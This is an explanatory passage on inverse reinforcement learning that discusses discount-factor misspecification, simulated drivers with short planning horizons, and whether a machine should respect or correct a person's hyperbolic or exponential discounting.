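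*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about discounting. It proves that if potential shaping leaves a model's predicted behaviour unchanged, as it does in most standard models, inference isn't robust to a wrong discount factor. If the analyst assumes a δ of 0.5, adding 0.5Φ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward doesn't affect the fit. But if someone later uses the reward with the true δ of 0.9, that extra term has the same effect as adding −0.4Φ(x′), and Φ can be large enough to outweigh the rest of the reward. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best.

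A known bias can even be useful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who plan a different number of steps ahead. The analyst knew how far ahead each driver planned and tried to identify which of four reward functions the driver had. The second column is again a geometric mean:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability the analyst gives to the true reward |
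|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With four possible rewards, 25% accuracy is no better than guessing. The far-sighted driver merges between two other cars whichever reward it has. The short-sighted driver leaves the road to overtake if it cares enough about speed and merges otherwise, so an observer can learn more about its reward from its behaviour.

This works only if the analyst knows about the short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased agents as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour altogether. The analyst didn't need to know the exact bias, though. Assuming a low discount factor for an agent whose actual bias was a short planning horizon still worked better than assuming noisy rationality. All of these agents were simulated, so we don't yet know how well this works for people, who have several biases at once.

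### Is discounting a value or a mistake?

Even if an analyst correctly infers how a person discounts the future, a machine acting on that person's behalf must still either adopt that discounting or correct it.

Evans and colleagues treat hyperbolic discounting as a departure from what people really want. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) adds that even a sophisticated agent can behave sub-optimally, because knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. So someone who knows about their bias and still smokes doesn't necessarily endorse smoking.

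The argument for correction is weaker when discounting is exponential, because the person's later preferences don't conflict with their earlier ones. Knox and colleagues (2022) treat the reward and the discount factor as jointly determining which behaviour is best. On this view, a machine that replaces a person's discount factor is pursuing someone else's goal. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, call an agent myopic if its discount factor is below the one its environment specifies. A programmer sets that number in a simulation, but no such number exists for a real person.

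For a hyperbolic discounter, the machine also has to decide whether to respect the person's discounting or treat it as a mistake. The two earlier accounts of the gym-goer, drawn from Skalse and Abate's example, predict the same behaviour. Without discounting, joining and exercising is worth 13 in one account and 3.45 in the other, so a machine that treats all discounting as a mistake recommends exercise in both. A machine that respects the person's own discounting at the start should recommend exercise in only one account, but it can't tell from behaviour which account is true.

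Measured impatience may also reflect circumstances rather than a value or a mistake, as with the households in Bamako that needed cash after an illness or a theft. A machine that treated their impatience as a mistake and locked their money away would have harmed them.

If we ask people which of their choices they endorse on reflection, their answers may depend on which arguments they have heard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people judged which answer to a choice puzzle was rational and then heard an argument for one of the answers, after which some changed their minds.
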